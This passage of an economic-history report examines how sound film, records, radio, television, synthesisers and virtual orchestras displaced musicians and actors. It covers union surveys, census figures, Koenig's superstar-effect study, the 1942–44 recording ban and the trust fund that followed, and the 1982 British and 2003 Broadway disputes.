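| Downtown, smaller | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood, first-class | 11 | 15 | 1 |
| Neighbourhood, smaller | 12 | 14 | 0 |
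| Theatres for Black audiences | 12 | 23 | 2 |
| Total | 48 | 193 | 72 |

The permanent workforce fell by 63%. Film-only theatres for white audiences lost 90% of their players, and theatres for Black audiences lost 91%. White theatres as a whole lost a smaller share only because they included three large houses with live acts. Even those three cut 17 of their 78 players, and six more each summer, although the Bureau had said in August that sound made no difference to such orchestras.

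Projectionists in Washington gained more in pay than in jobs when sound film arrived. Before sound, the city's white theatres had 69 licensed operators and 34 assistants. Afterwards they had 107 licensed operators, a net gain of only four people, because the assistants had become operators. The former assistants' wages rose from about $15 a week to at least $40.

With the union's help, the Bureau also tried to find out what had become of 101 white musicians whom the theatres had dismissed.

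| Situation about a year later | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music, mainly in hotels and restaurants | 11 |
| Part-time work in music, including teaching | 19 |
| Work in another occupation | 21 |
| No job, but support from a spouse or child | 13 |
| No job and no support | 9 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Unknown | 8 |

Only 30 of the 101 were known to have paid musical work, and for most of them it was part-time. Some of the full-time jobs had been taken from other players, as several hotel and restaurant bands had dismissed their own musicians to hire better ones from the theatres. The Bureau counted only the musicians whom the theatres had dropped, so the table leaves out the hotel and restaurant players they replaced.

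The Bureau's representative visited about fifty of the musicians' homes. An organist who had earned $62 a week became chief uster in a theatre at $10 a week, plus $15 for doing its advertising, and later an assistant manager at $40. A widow with two children went from $42.50 a week as an organist to $16 in a department store, then about $25 in a clothing shop. A 56-year-old player who knew no other trade was living on savings that he feared would not last the winter. A few had done well. One of them, a pianist, already had an advertising business, which grew by more than half once he worked on it full time. The representative found only two or three cases of severe need, but most of the musicians were unhappy in their new situation and hoped to return to music.

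Radio provided some new work. One Washington station paid local musicians $8,133 in 1930 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931, when the average was about $1,000 a week. The hundred permanent jobs that white theatres had cut would have paid $5,000 a week in total, assuming an average wage of $50, which is probably too low. The union's president estimated that 500 to 600 musicians nationwide earned a living from broadcasting, not counting star performers.

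### Sound or the Depression?

The union's figures run from 1928 to 1931, so they include the start of the Depression, which could have put many musicians out of work even without new technology. But the Depression is an unlikely explanation for the first year's losses, because most of the theatres that had sound by January 1931 installed it in 1929, largely before the stock market crashed that October. About 1,300 American theatres had sound in January 1929. The number was a little under 9,000 by the end of that year, according to *When the Talkies Came to Hollywood* (1956), and the Bureau counted 13,128 out of 21,993 in January 1931.

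Cinemas were also busier than ever. In July 1929 the general manager of Fox said they were doing 30% more business than in 1928. Allegro reports that weekly attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930. *Hollywood 1929-1941* gives a higher figure for 1930, 110 million, and a fall to between 60 and 75 million by 1933. Both sources show high attendance in 1930, by which time 5,920 musicians had already dropped out of the levy accounts. Higher demand for films did not help the musicians, because a film with a soundtrack needed no accompanist.

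The causes are harder to separate for 1930–31. Attendance had begun to fall, and owners were cutting live acts to save money. The levy also covered musicians in playhouses, where the number of resident drama companies fell from 140 in 1929 to 80 at the end of 1930. Some of the 4,065 jobs lost that year would probably have gone even without sound. But contracts had delayed many dismissals, as in Washington, so cuts made during the Depression could still have resulted from sound equipment that theatres had installed before it.

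The best evidence that sound was the main cause comes from Washington, where theatres made deep cuts during a relatively mild slump. A stronger test would compare towns that got sound early with towns that got it late, much as the economist Felix Koenig later did with television. The Bureau's annual national totals do not allow this comparison.

The Depression made displacement far more damaging. In 1931, 443 members of Washington's union branch regarded music as their main source of income, but only 210 of them had permanent or temporary work as musicians. A dismissed theatre pianist had to compete for hotel jobs and pupils with more than 200 others who had no work as musicians.

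### Musicians in the census

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation and Industry Statistics, 1930 and 1940* gives 139,112 musicians and music teachers in 1910, 130,165 in 1920 and 165,044 in 1930, a fall of 6% in the 1910s followed by a rise of 27% in the 1920s. On their own, these totals show no sign that sound film harmed musicians.

Officials took the 1930 census in April, before Washington's theatres had made their cuts, so it came too early to show the full effect. It also counted "gainful workers", people who gave an occupation whether or not they had work in it, so an unemployed cinema organist could still appear as a musician. The census category was also much broader than theatre work. Even in 1928–29, the 19,780 theatre musicians in the union's accounts equalled only 12% of the 1930 total. Losing half of them would have reduced the profession by about 6%, which growth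 in teaching or dance bands could easily hide.

The 1940 census also counted people without jobs. It replaced "gainful workers" with the "labor force", which includes people looking for work as well as those who have it, and the comparative figures leave out only those seeking their first job. An unemployed theatre violinist looking for an engagement in 1940 still counted as a musician, unlike one who had become a clerk. The difference between the 1930 and 1940 figures therefore reflects both the new definition and people's decisions to leave the trade, and cannot be used to determine how many musicians were working.

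### Britain

British cinemas converted to sound slightly later, with a similar effect. Izod cites figures from the Glasgow branch of the Musicians' Union, which recorded 70 unemployed musicians in Scotland in September 1929, when 14 cinemas had sound. A year later, all but 27 cinemas had sound, and between 480 and 500 musicians were out of work. The slump also deepened that year, but it is unlikely to be the only cause of a sevenfold rise in unemployment while nearly all of Scotland's cinemas were converting.

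In June 1931, 4,478 musicians across Britain were registered as wholly unemployed, according to Hansard (1931), the record of parliamentary debates. When a member asked how far sound film was responsible, the Minister of Labour, Margaret Bondfield, replied that no information was available and doubted that she could find a comparable figure from before sound film.

Some employers used the growing pool of experienced players to push down wages in the jobs that remained. Teaching was a poor alternative, because fewer families would pay to train a child for a profession with no openings, and radio and the gramophone had made music easy to get at home.

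### The campaign against "canned" music

American musicians had some early success in delaying the cuts. In St. Louis in 1927, they won full pay for seven weeks in which a theatre showed sound films and they did not play. The following year, one theatre there kept seven musicians on a full week's wage to play for two or three minutes between films. But by August 1928 most owners and union branches were agreeing to keep the existing pay scale and employ smaller orchestras, according to *Labor Troubles*. The union's president, Joseph Weber, said at the time that the union had lost only about 350 jobs nationally. By the end of that year, as many as 2,600 theatre musicians were looking for work.

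The national union appealed to the public. The 2% levy had raised $1.5 million by the end of 1928, and the union spent heavily on advertisements against "canned" (recorded) music. One showed an iron man ripping the strings from a harp while a dog howled and an angel wept. Audiences kept going to sound films. In San Francisco, the local union sued unsuccessfully in 1929 to stop theatres from using sound equipment unless they also employed an organist or an orchestra.

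Members of the New York branch instead wanted a share of the income from the new technology. In 1929 a committee proposed royalties on sound films and a 25% increase in the price of recorded music, with the proceeds going to a relief fund for musicians. The fund would not have restored anyone's job, but it would have offset some of the musicians' losses.

In 1936 the branch turned to picketing cinemas and calling for boycotts. It said its members had lost their jobs because owners had cut orchestras to increase profits, and it denied that it was fighting the machine. It gave up in July 1937, after the national union refused to support direct action against the studios or a ban on recording, though the union did ban recording in 1942–44. The length of the dispute is further evidence that the loss was permanent, because the worst of the Depression had passed by 1936 and theatre owners still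 did not want their orchestras back.

### Studio players and composers

Paid work in film music moved to Hollywood, where it employed far fewer people. In April 1929 the *New York Times* predicted that sound studios would be good for musicians, because a silent studio had employed two to four players and a sound studio now kept two or more orchestras on hand. The union's Los Angeles branch also expected to benefit. But in 1930 Weber estimated that the entire film music industry employed about 250 studio players. By 1931, some forty theatre musicians had lost their jobs for each of those studio players.

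Successful songwriters did much better. Studios wanted musicals and theme songs, and Irving Berlin, Jerome Kern and many others signed lucrative contracts. *The Birth of the Talkies* reports that George and Ira Gershwin accepted $100,000 from Fox at the end of 1929 to write the songs for one film, roughly what 25 theatre musicians would earn in a year at $75 a week. This is a clear case of the superstar effect, although one famous contract is little evidence of what ordinary composers earned. Weber estimated that musicians as a whole had lost $20 million in income since sound arrived.

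Sound also created technical and literary jobs. *Hands of Hollywood* (1929) lists sound engineers, operators of recording equipment, composers of incidental music, dialogue writers and dialogue directors among the new jobs. But the number was small. In March 1930 Carl Dreher warned applicants in a cinematographers' annual that Hollywood had fewer than a thousand sound jobs and that all were taken.

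### Film actors

Soundtracks changed what studios needed from actors but did not replace them. The best-known actor to suffer was John Gilbert, a romantic star whose slight voice made a preview audience laugh at his first sound film in 1929. Others, including Gary Cooper and Joan Crawford, became more popular, and sound revived several fading careers. *The Birth of the Talkies* calls it a myth that most silent stars failed as soon as they spoke. Individual stories can't settle the matter, because acting careers often ended abruptly in the silent era too.

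Hanssen (2019), in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, examined nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940. His main measure is the hazard rate, the probability that an actor still working in films at a given time will leave in the next period. Compared with the transition to sound, the rate was 30–50% lower in the silent era and only about 10% lower in the sound era that followed.

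As an illustration, if 20% of active actors left films in each year of the transition, the corresponding rate would be 10–14% in the silent era and 18% in the later sound era. Of 1,000 actors, about 510 would still be working after three years at the transition rate, compared with about 640–730 at the silent-era rates and about 550 at the later sound-era rate. Film acting had become riskier, and most of the added risk remained after the transition.

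In the published version of the study, Hanssen (2020) finds that the number of actors employed in films also increased substantially in the sound era, but that both minor actors and major stars faced a higher risk of losing their careers during the transition. Many of the jobs went to newcomers. Actors' Equity, the stage actors' union, said studios had brought in 2,800 people for sound films, most of them already its members.

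The hazard rates compare one period with another, so they also reflect other changes in Hollywood, including the Depression. Hiring more newcomers could also raise the rates if studios gave many of them only one or two small parts, but this would not explain why major stars also left at a higher rate. Film casts grew while the stage was shrinking, so their growth does not measure acting work as a whole. Some of the stage actors who moved to Hollywood had lost work as audiences turned to films.

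The studios' casting agency made 330,397 daily placements of crowd-scene extras in 1927 and 252,446 in 1930, a fall of 24%, according to *Evidence study no. 25 of the motion picture industry* (1935). Early sound films had smaller casts and fewer crowd scenes, which probably accounts for part of the decline. But 1927 was an unusually good year, and the 1930 figure was only 3% below the 259,259 placements made in 1926.

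## Records, radio, television and live performers

Records copy performances, and broadcasts carry them to people elsewhere. Unlike synthesisers and image generators, they don't create new material, but they still displace artists because one performer can now serve audiences that once needed hundreds. Sound film worked in the same way and eliminated the jobs of about half of America's theatre musicians in two years.

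The performer who makes the copy is still an artist and may earn far more than before, so how income is divided matters even more here than it did with photography.

### The superstar model

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how such technology can turn small differences in talent into large differences in income. His argument requires that performers can reach more people at little extra cost and that audiences prefer one good performance to several mediocre ones. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), the economist Felix Koenig illustrated this preference by saying that watching two mediocre comedians is much less rewarding than watching one good show.

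In an invented example, Anna and Ben each give one concert a week in a 500-seat hall, in a town where 10,000 people would like to hear them. A listener will pay up to $1.10 to hear Anna and $1.00 to hear Ben. Both fill their halls, so Anna takes in $550 a week and Ben takes in $500. She earns 10% more than he does, in proportion to how much more listeners value her singing.

Then a television station opens, and either singer can reach all 10,000 people at no extra cost. Suppose each person wants one concert a week and likes a broadcast as much as a seat in the hall. Ben could earn $300 a week in another job, so he won't sing for less than three cents a viewer. Anna can charge almost ten cents more than that, or just under 13 cents, without losing anyone to him. She earns nearly $1,300 a week, and Ben takes the other job.

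Anna sings no better than before, but her ten-cent advantage is now worth $1,000 a week with 10,000 listeners, up from $50 when she had 500. Total income from singing has risen from $1,050 to about $1,300. Listeners pay roughly an eighth of the old price, and half of the singers have left the trade.

Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, applies the same reasoning to a whole profession. In his model each theatre hires one entertainer, and the best entertainers work in the largest theatres, where their talent brings in the most money. A theatre of size *s* that hires an entertainer of talent *t* has revenue

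*Y* = *π*(*st*)^(1/*φ*),

where *π* is the price of entertainment and *φ* measures how difficult it is to perform on a large scale. If *φ* is 1, doubling *st* doubles the revenue. If a new technology lowers *φ* to 0.5, doubling *st* quadruples it.

Koenig assumes that talent and theatre size both follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are very large and most are small. The share of entertainers who earn more than an amount *ω* is then proportional to *ω*^(−*φ*/(*α*+*β*)), where *α* and *β* describe how unequal the theatres and the talents are. If this exponent is −3, eight times as many entertainers earn more than $10,000 as earn more than $20,000. If the technology then lowers *φ* by a third, the exponent becomes −2 and the ratio falls to four. Very high incomes become less rare, and the change is greater at higher incomes.

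The model therefore predicts strong growth in the number of entertainers with extremely high incomes and weaker growth just below that level. It also predicts fewer mid-paid jobs and lower total employment, because some performers can no longer earn as much as they would in other work. If lower prices led people to buy enough additional entertainment, ordinary performers could keep their jobs, so the predicted losses depend on Koenig's assumption that demand is not that elastic.

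### The rollout of American television

Early American television was a good test of the model because it created stars town by town. Stations mostly broadcast live from studios near their antennas and relayed programmes from elsewhere sparingly because the picture was poor. A local show could still reach far more people than a stage act. Theatres before television held between 400 and 12,000 people, while the average local television market in 1949 had a potential audience of about 62,000.

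One of these local stars was Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian and played in a jewelled turban on the Los Angeles station KTLA. His programme aired several days a week, and readers of a local television guide voted him the local personality who most deserved national recognition.

Koenig divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and used the censuses of 1940, 1950, 1960 and 1970 to count the actors, dancers, musicians, athletes and some other entertainers in each. He used difference-in-differences to compare markets where television stations opened with those where they did not. Around 1949, stations were filming in only about 5% of the markets. The government had ranked places for licences largely by fixed characteristics such as population, so the opening of a station did not reflect the prospects of local entertainers.

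The table shows how a local station changed the number of entertainers at different levels of the national wage distribution.

| Position among all American wage earners | Effect on the number of local entertainers |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | Roughly doubled |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Rose by about half, but the estimate is also compatible with no change |
| 90th to 95th percentile | Rose slightly |
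| 25th to 90th percentile | Fell |
| Bottom quarter | Rose |

Without a station, about 4% of entertainers would have earned enough to be in the top 1% of American wage earners. Each station raised that share by about four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 6.6 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. In the larger markets, the best-paid 1% of entertainers increased their share of all entertainers' income by 57%.

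To estimate the effect on total employment, Koenig compared places that could receive a television signal with places that could not. A town without a studio could still lose live work when its residents stayed home to watch a station in the next city. Entertainer employment fell by about 13% where a signal was available. This estimate is less certain than the one for top incomes. Its confidence interval runs from about 1% to 22%, and adjusting for differences in the local population reduces the estimated loss to about 11%, which is just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

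Several places that were next in line for a station in 1948 provide a further check. They had to wait because the Federal Communications Commission, which licensed the stations, found an error in its method of predicting signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. If stations had opened where entertainers were about to prosper anyway, the number of top earners should have risen in these places too. Koenig found no such rise, which is strong evidence that television caused the increase elsewhere. The evidence on total employment is weaker. Koenig estimates that employment rose by about 5% where the blocked stations' signals would have reached, but the margin of error includes a fall of 10%.

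After videotape arrived in 1956, stations could broadcast programmes recorded anywhere, and filming moved to national centres. By 1970 the towns that had once had local studios no longer had an unusual number of top-earning entertainers. Pandit tried to become a national star and failed, and by the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at shopping mall openings. The reversal is less clear in a coarser comparison of whole states, which Koenig made to include tax data from 1916. In that comparison, the effect of local studios almost disappeared in 1960 but had partly returned in 1970.

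Most of the leading television performers of 1949 were already successful before television. Koenig traced 59 of them to the 1940 census. About 60% had been in the top tenth of earners, after allowing for age, education and sex, and fewer than 5% had been in the bottom tenth. Television executives openly recruited established names, and many early programmes were vaudeville shows in front of a camera. The study does not follow the performers who lost work.

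Stars also needed more than one possible employer to benefit. In markets with a single station, the number of top earners barely changed. Where stations competed, the increase was about nine percentage points larger, though this estimate is imprecise. A station with no rival could apparently keep most of the extra revenue a popular performer brought in.

The 13% fall covers only Koenig's five occupations, which leave out writers, camera operators, set builders and technicians. His results therefore cannot show how far new jobs behind the camera offset the loss of performers. The five occupations also include athletes, whom few people would count as artists. The income data are wages, which omit much of what self-employed performers earned. Because the census was taken only every ten years, it cannot show how quickly people lost work or how long they went without it.

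The effects of the later national television industry are even harder to assess, because by 1969 a signal reached the whole mainland and left no unaffected area for comparison. National programmes could draw on a much larger audience to pay their stars, and they competed with live performers everywhere at once. The number of entertainers per head grew more slowly between 1940 and 1970 than employment in other leisure occupations, but many things besides television changed in those thirty years.

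### The recording ban of 1942–44

Performers who lost work to television got no share of what the stars gained. The American Federation of Musicians had already tried to get musicians who lost work to records a share of the gains. *Sound Work* (2013), a study of the union's bans, explains that its advertisements had failed to keep recorded sound out of cinemas, and that by the early 1940s its main concern was radio stations and jukeboxes using records in place of live musicians.

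*The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953), a history of the musicians' union, reports that households bought about 80% of records, jukebox operators 19% and radio stations only 1%. But a station could play the same disc repeatedly. Music filled nearly three-quarters of radio time, and more than half of that music was recorded, on ordinary records or on transcriptions, discs made specially for broadcasting.

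On 1 August 1942 the union's president, James Petrillo, stopped his members from making records. The companies could hold out for some time because they had stockpiled recordings, and they also reissued old ones. They recorded singers with vocal groups instead of an orchestra, until Petrillo warned the leading singers against it. A wartime shortage of shellac limited the number of discs they could press in any case.

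In February 1943 the union proposed that the companies pay a fee on every record into a fund for unemployed musicians. AFM Local 802's *The Silence Was Deafening*, an article from the New York branch, calls this proposal novel because it asked employers to share responsibility for unemployment that new technology had caused. The companies refused to pay for musicians they had never employed, and they objected to giving the union sole control of the money.

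Decca, one of the three largest companies in the dispute, signed in September 1943. Columbia and RCA Victor took the case to the National War Labor Board, where a panel concluded that radio had not displaced live music and recommended against any royalty. The full board disagreed with the panel about the royalty. It ordered the musicians back to work but also ordered the companies to negotiate payments to a fund. Petrillo rejected the order, then refused President Roosevelt's request to comply. By then Decca was recording almost all the new songs, and the violinist Jascha Heifetz had ended his exclusive contract with RCA Victor to record for Decca. Columbia and RCA Victor signed in November 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began.

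The contracts eventually covered about 600 companies. The fee rose from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record (0.7% of the price) to five cents on a two-dollar record (2.5%). Companies that rented transcriptions to radio stations paid 3% of their revenue from those rentals.

Because record prices did not rise, radio stations paid nothing extra for the records they played. The union also gained no direct control over jukeboxes. Households bought four-fifths of all records, so most of the money probably came from sales for home use, to which the union had never objected. The businesses it blamed for displacing its members contributed very little.

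### How much work the fund bought

The companies paid in more than $4.5 million under these contracts, and the union spent almost all of it between 1947 and 1950. It paid members to give free performances in veterans' hospitals, schools and other public places, rather than sending cheques to people who had lost their jobs. Dances for teenagers were the most common kind of performance, and symphony concerts the least common.

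The first allocation gave each local branch $10.43 per member. The three largest branches received that amount for only their first 5,000 members and $2 for each additional member, so one with 10,000 members would have received about $6.20 per member. This favoured musicians in smaller places over those in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles.

The fund paid for nearly 19,000 performances and more than 450,000 single engagements, or about 24 players per performance. Players earned an average of about $10 per engagement, when the union rate for a three-hour recording session was $41.25.

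These engagements added up to little regular employment. In 1949, 2,450 staff musicians at radio stations together earned $10.75 million, or almost $4,400 each on average. The fund's spending of about $1.5 million a year would have paid for about 340 jobs at that salary. By comparison, American theatres had cut about 10,000 musicians' jobs between 1928 and 1931.

The money did not necessarily reach the people who had lost work. Under most of the contracts, the fund's only stated purpose was to foster musical culture by employing live musicians. Some members complained that branches favoured particular players and did not always hire the unemployed, although Leiter attributes many of these complaints to disgruntled members. Branches also had no simple way to tell who had lost work to recording, since a violinist might be short of work because of records, a local slump or the quality of his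 playing.

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a general labour relations law, restricted funds that a union controlled alone. After a second recording ban, which lasted for most of 1948, the companies and the union set up the Music Performance Trust Fund under an independent trustee. The companies chose the first trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, a lawyer who had run a radio station. The new fund could also hire musicians who did not belong to the union. It did not solve unemployment. Variety (1950) reported in March of that year that unemployment in the New York branch was still bad, and that union officials there were asking the city to put on more free concerts.

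### Objections to the fund

Much of the press was hostile from the start. Motion Picture Herald (1944) collected newspaper reactions to the settlement, including one from the *New York World-Telegram* that called it "taxation without representation". Broadcasters denied there was anything to compensate. In NAB Reports (1948), their trade association's bulletin, the association's president argued that musicians were not unemployed and that technology had created more work for them. He pointed out that full-time staff musicians at radio stations averaged $86.95 for a week of about 25 hours.

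Radio created well-paid jobs. It employed 2,450 staff musicians in 1949, at least four times the union's estimate of how many had made a living from broadcasting in 1931. But only 501 of more than 2,100 licensed AM stations employed musicians throughout the year, and the wages of those who had jobs are no evidence that other musicians could find work.

The musicians who made the records complained instead that the fund took money they had earned. In Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), the session musician Jay Berliner argues that the two bans left recording musicians without recording work for about a third of the 1940s, and that the resulting royalties went to other people. He says that most recipients were part-timers who made their living outside music, and repeats a widespread suspicion that Petrillo used the money to win votes from small branches at the union's conventions.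 But Rosenbaum, whom the companies had appointed, praised the way the union had run the first fund, according to Heinl News Service (1949).

Each person received only a small payment. Berliner quotes a magazine report that the trust fund distributed $2.08 million among 179,000 people in 1955, an average of $11.60. This was a token amount if the aim was to compensate musicians for losing a living, but it was more useful as a subsidy for free concerts, because even a small fee could pay for an afternoon's performance.

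Petrillo's 1951 agreement with the television networks may have destroyed some of the work it was supposed to support. A producer who wanted to hire musicians first had to pay the fund 5% of the programme's entire budget, or $1,000 on a $20,000 programme. Producers could avoid the fee by hiring no musicians, which gave them a reason to do so. By 1955, according to Berliner, 80% of these programmes used recorded library music from abroad. His account is openly partisan, and cheap foreign recordings might have been attractive even without the fee. The fee on records was different, since a company that wanted to sell new orchestral records still had to employ an orchestra.

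Broadcasting Telecasting reported that by 1956 the trust fund was worth $14 million and that Hollywood musicians complained they were its main contributors and got too little in return. The fund's largest source of money at the time was the sale of old films to television. The trumpeter Cecil Read led a revolt in Los Angeles, and the rebels sued the union for $15 million. In December 1956 Rosenbaum filed his own case, *Rosenbaum v. Melnikoff* (1958), asking a New York court to uphold the trust agreements against some 40 musicians there.

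The rebels founded a rival union, which won the right to bargain for television musicians in 1958. It gave up the 5% payment in exchange for a promise of at least one recording session for every 13 episodes of a programme. In 1961 the American Federation of Musicians persuaded the rebels to return by agreeing that half of the money due to the trust fund would go to the musicians who had made the records. It also set up a pension plan for musicians in casual employment and eventually settled the lawsuits for $3.5 million.

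The Music Performance Trust Fund was still giving grants for free concerts on its seventieth anniversary, at fees in line with local union rates, according to AFM Local 47's *Music Performance Trust Fund celebrates 70 years*. Under the union's current recording agreement, record companies pay a small percentage of their revenue from sales and streaming into several funds, according to AFM's *SRLA Signatory Packet* (2026).

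## Synthesisers, drum machines and session musicians

Record companies in the 1940s still had to hire musicians, but electronic instruments later allowed producers to make recordings, and eventually stage shows, with fewer players. Most at risk were session musicians, freelancers hired by the hour to play on records, film scores, television programmes and advertisements.

### What each machine replaced

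A synthesiser generates tones electronically, and the player can adjust them to resemble a flute, a trumpet or no acoustic instrument at all. The consumer market began in 1970 with the Minimoog, by the American engineer Bob Moog. It played one note at a time, but later models could play chords, so one keyboard player could cover the parts of a string or brass section. MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths* calls the orchestral sounds of early-1980s synthesisers "absolutely rubbish", but they did not have to be good, because one player cost much less than a section.

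The producers of the Broadway musical *Grand Hotel* had hired eight string players on top of the 18 musicians that their union contract required, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Strike Out the Band?*. They later replaced all eight with one synthesiser player to save money, which reduced the orchestra from 26 players to 19. The new player was also a union member, so one member gained a job and eight lost theirs.

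Drum machines began as accompaniment for solo organists. In the Wurlitzer SideMan of 1959, a motor turned a wheel of electrical contacts that set off percussion sounds. Smith explains in the doctoral thesis *Beatbox* (2024) that such machines offered only fixed patterns, such as a waltz or a bossa nova. Roland's CR-78 of 1978 contained a microprocessor, so users could create and store their own rhythms. On a typical programmable machine, the user divides the pattern into 16 steps and chooses which drums sound on each one. A producer could then make a drum track without a drummer or the slow job of recording a drum kit. But some used the machine alongside a drummer, as on Blondie's "Heart of Glass" (1979), where a CR-78 pattern runs under Clem Burke's drumming.

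A sampler stores a short digital recording of a real instrument and plays it back at different pitches from a keyboard. Companies that sell libraries of these recordings hire whole orchestras to make them. The players earn a fee, but a composer who buys a library may then produce dozens of scores without hiring an orchestra.

Home recording took work from studios and their engineers. In Los Angeles in 1988, bands were adding guitars and backing vocals at home and charging the record company $500 a day to use their own rooms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Record Studios Face the Music*. One studio's hourly rate had fallen from $205 to $145. Home studios were only part of the reason. Standardised equipment had also made it easier to open a professional studio, and the number in the city grew from about 15 in 1969 to 50 to 60 in 1979 and 125 to 175 in 1988. One studio manager thought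 there was more recording than ever, spread over more places. Software later made home recording far cheaper, and by 2015 a musician could imitate the sound of a famous studio on a laptop for a few thousand dollars.

### How much session work disappeared

Session work had always gone to a small group. The pianist Dick Hyman, who played in New York studios from the 1950s into the 1980s, estimates in Hamilton College's *In the Studios part 1* that about 200 people did most of the city's recording. In Los Angeles, 10% of the union's members paid nearly 90% of the dues it charged on earnings, according to *For the Record* (Burlingame, 1997), a history of recording musicians. If all 200 of the New York players had lost their work, the loss would have equalled less than half a per cent of the roughly 53,000 musicians, music directors and composers on American payrolls in 1999, so national statistics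 are of little use for studying session players.

A producer who used a synthesiser saved both the session musicians' wages and their residuals, which are payments they receive when a studio sells the film for broadcast or in another new format. Musicians on a major film earned about $100 an hour in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the rise of streaming could turn Hollywood musicians into an endangered* (2019). A musician who worked three six-hour days would earn $1,800, and residuals could eventually add as much as $3,600.

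The most direct figure on lost work comes from a survey by the New York branch of the American Federation of Musicians. Pawlo (2024), the branch's former recording representative, recalls in *The only thing constant is change* that the survey found 40% fewer players on recording contracts for 1983–84, when sampled sounds were replacing instrumentalists in commercial music. He was writing forty years later and doesn't give the underlying numbers. The survey covered only union contracts, and record companies in those years were also making fewer albums on tighter budgets.

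A later collapse in New York had a different explanation. *A View from Behind the Glass* (Bubacz and Manchester, 2008) reports that musicians' wages from film and television recording were nearly 72% lower from January 2007 to June 2008 than in the previous 18 months. At a meeting in July 2008, Manchester, a studio engineer, pointed to projects that had gone to Eastern Europe and to non-union studios in Seattle (Allegro, *Meeting of the Minds*, 2008). Live musicians were still playing those scores, but in cheaper places. A steep fall in wages in one city's union records is therefore weak evidence of automation unless other evidence rules out relocation.

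Estrin (2020), in *The Clarinet in the New York Commercial Recording Studio (Part 1)*, says that synthesisers, computer music and home studios greatly reduced the number of live sessions. He was among the first clarinettists producers called, and he worked in the studios until 2000, so clarinettists who were lower in demand may have lost their work much earlier. Wally Heider, a retired studio owner, said in 1988 that five keyboard players and perhaps one drummer now did the work of a 60-piece film orchestra. That was true of some scores, but big-budget films continued to use orchestras.

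### The British dispute of 1982

According to Angliss in *Material Culture and Electronic Sound*, musicians' unions in Britain and the United States called the early rhythm machines and samplers dehumanising. In 1967 the British Musicians' Union warned against "robot drummers" such as the SideMan. It also tried to stop the use of the Mellotron, a keyboard that played tapes of real instruments. *Under suspicion* (Roy, 2023) describes the union's embargo on recording library music in Britain, which lasted from 1965 to 1978. Library music is stock music that film and television producers can license instead of commissioning a score.

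The best-known dispute began in January 1982, when the American singer Barry Manilow toured Britain with synthesiser players instead of the orchestra he had used before. On 23 May the union's Central London branch passed a motion to ban synthesisers, drum machines and any electronic device "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments". Members were most worried about theatre orchestras in the West End. Some synthesiser players, many of whom belonged to the union, responded by forming a short-lived Union of Sound Synthesists.

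Accounts differ on what the national union did next. MusicRadar reports that the union's executive committee passed a ban later that year and lifted it in 1997. Duxson (2022) writes in *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* that a ban was never official policy and that the committee's November resolution was much more nuanced, but he also mentions a ban that the union lifted in the late 1990s.

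In One Two Testing's interview *Gig Tactics* (1985), the union's general secretary, John Morton, denied that the union had a policy against synthesisers. The rules he described were not a ban, though he had reason to play down the dispute in a magazine for rock musicians. The union might insist on ten players for an engagement it thought warranted ten. It did not object if someone used a sampler to create a string quartet, but an arranger who hired two string players and filled out the sound with a synthesiser to avoid paying a full section could expect the union to object. The union had apparently never put this distinction in writing.

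The union's membership stayed at about 38,000 in the early 1980s, but membership is a poor measure of who was working. The union also admitted people who operated the new machines.

### The Broadway strike of 2003

Broadway musicians had stronger protection because their contract set a minimum number of players for each theatre. A 25-day strike in 1975 closed all nine musicals then running and ended with minimums of up to 26 players, according to *The History of Broadway Theatre Minimums* by Local 802, the New York branch of the musicians' union. Leibowitz (2003) recalls in *Broadway Epilogue* that Gerald Schoenfeld, who negotiated for the theatres in the 1970s, threatened to use a Moog synthesiser if the musicians went on strike over minimums.

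By 2003 the producers had a more capable substitute in the virtual orchestra, a computer system that plays the parts of an orchestral score. Their association, the League of American Theatres and Producers, wanted to cut the minimum number of musicians from 24–26 to seven and add a virtual orchestra, according to Untapped Cities' *8. March 7-11, 2003 Strike* (2020). The Christian Science Monitor's *A Broadway showstopper*, written during the strike, gives the League's target as 15. The figures probably come from different stages of the negotiations. The League said it would use the virtual orchestra only if the musicians went on strike, but the union expected producers to replace nearly everyone in the pit eventually.

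On 7 March, 325 Broadway musicians walked out. The producers had promised to continue with virtual orchestras, but 650 actors and 350 stagehands refused to cross the picket lines. Every musical closed except *Cabaret*, which had a different contract. The strike therefore did not test whether audiences would pay Broadway prices for musicals with virtual orchestras.

The strike ended early on 11 March. The union accepted a minimum of 18 or 19 players in the 13 largest theatres, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Broadway musicians end strike, cut number of players*, and the League agreed to keep it there for ten years. In the biggest theatres this was a cut of about a quarter. If all 13 had dropped seven players, about 90 positions would have gone, but producers could still hire more than the minimum. Local 802's *Broadway Musicians Take a Stand* says the musicians were deeply disappointed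 but thought it was the best deal they could get. The League had won the right to use smaller orchestras without putting a virtual one in the pit. The threat of a substitute can therefore reduce the number of jobs for musicians by weakening their bargaining position.

### Programmers and solo producers

Morton expected drummers to become drum-machine programmers, and some of his union's session players did operate synthesisers and drum machines. But Smith notes that the new machines also let people who had never played the drums program drum parts.

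His main examples are Prince, who was already a recording artist when he took up the Linn LM-1 drum machine, and Juan Atkins, a pioneer of Detroit techno. New record labels and distributors grew up around electronic genres. Techno was built around the machines from the start, so not every programmed record took a job from a drummer. But audiences may have spent money on techno that they would otherwise have spent on bands.

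A producer working alone at home does jobs that once went to several players and an engineer. Some session musicians adapted, and by 2000 they were recording their parts in home studios and sending them to clients. However, much of the music recorded at home would otherwise have gone unrecorded, so it took no work from anyone. The producer Steve Albini recalled that most bands of the 1970s and 1980s broke up without ever making a recording.

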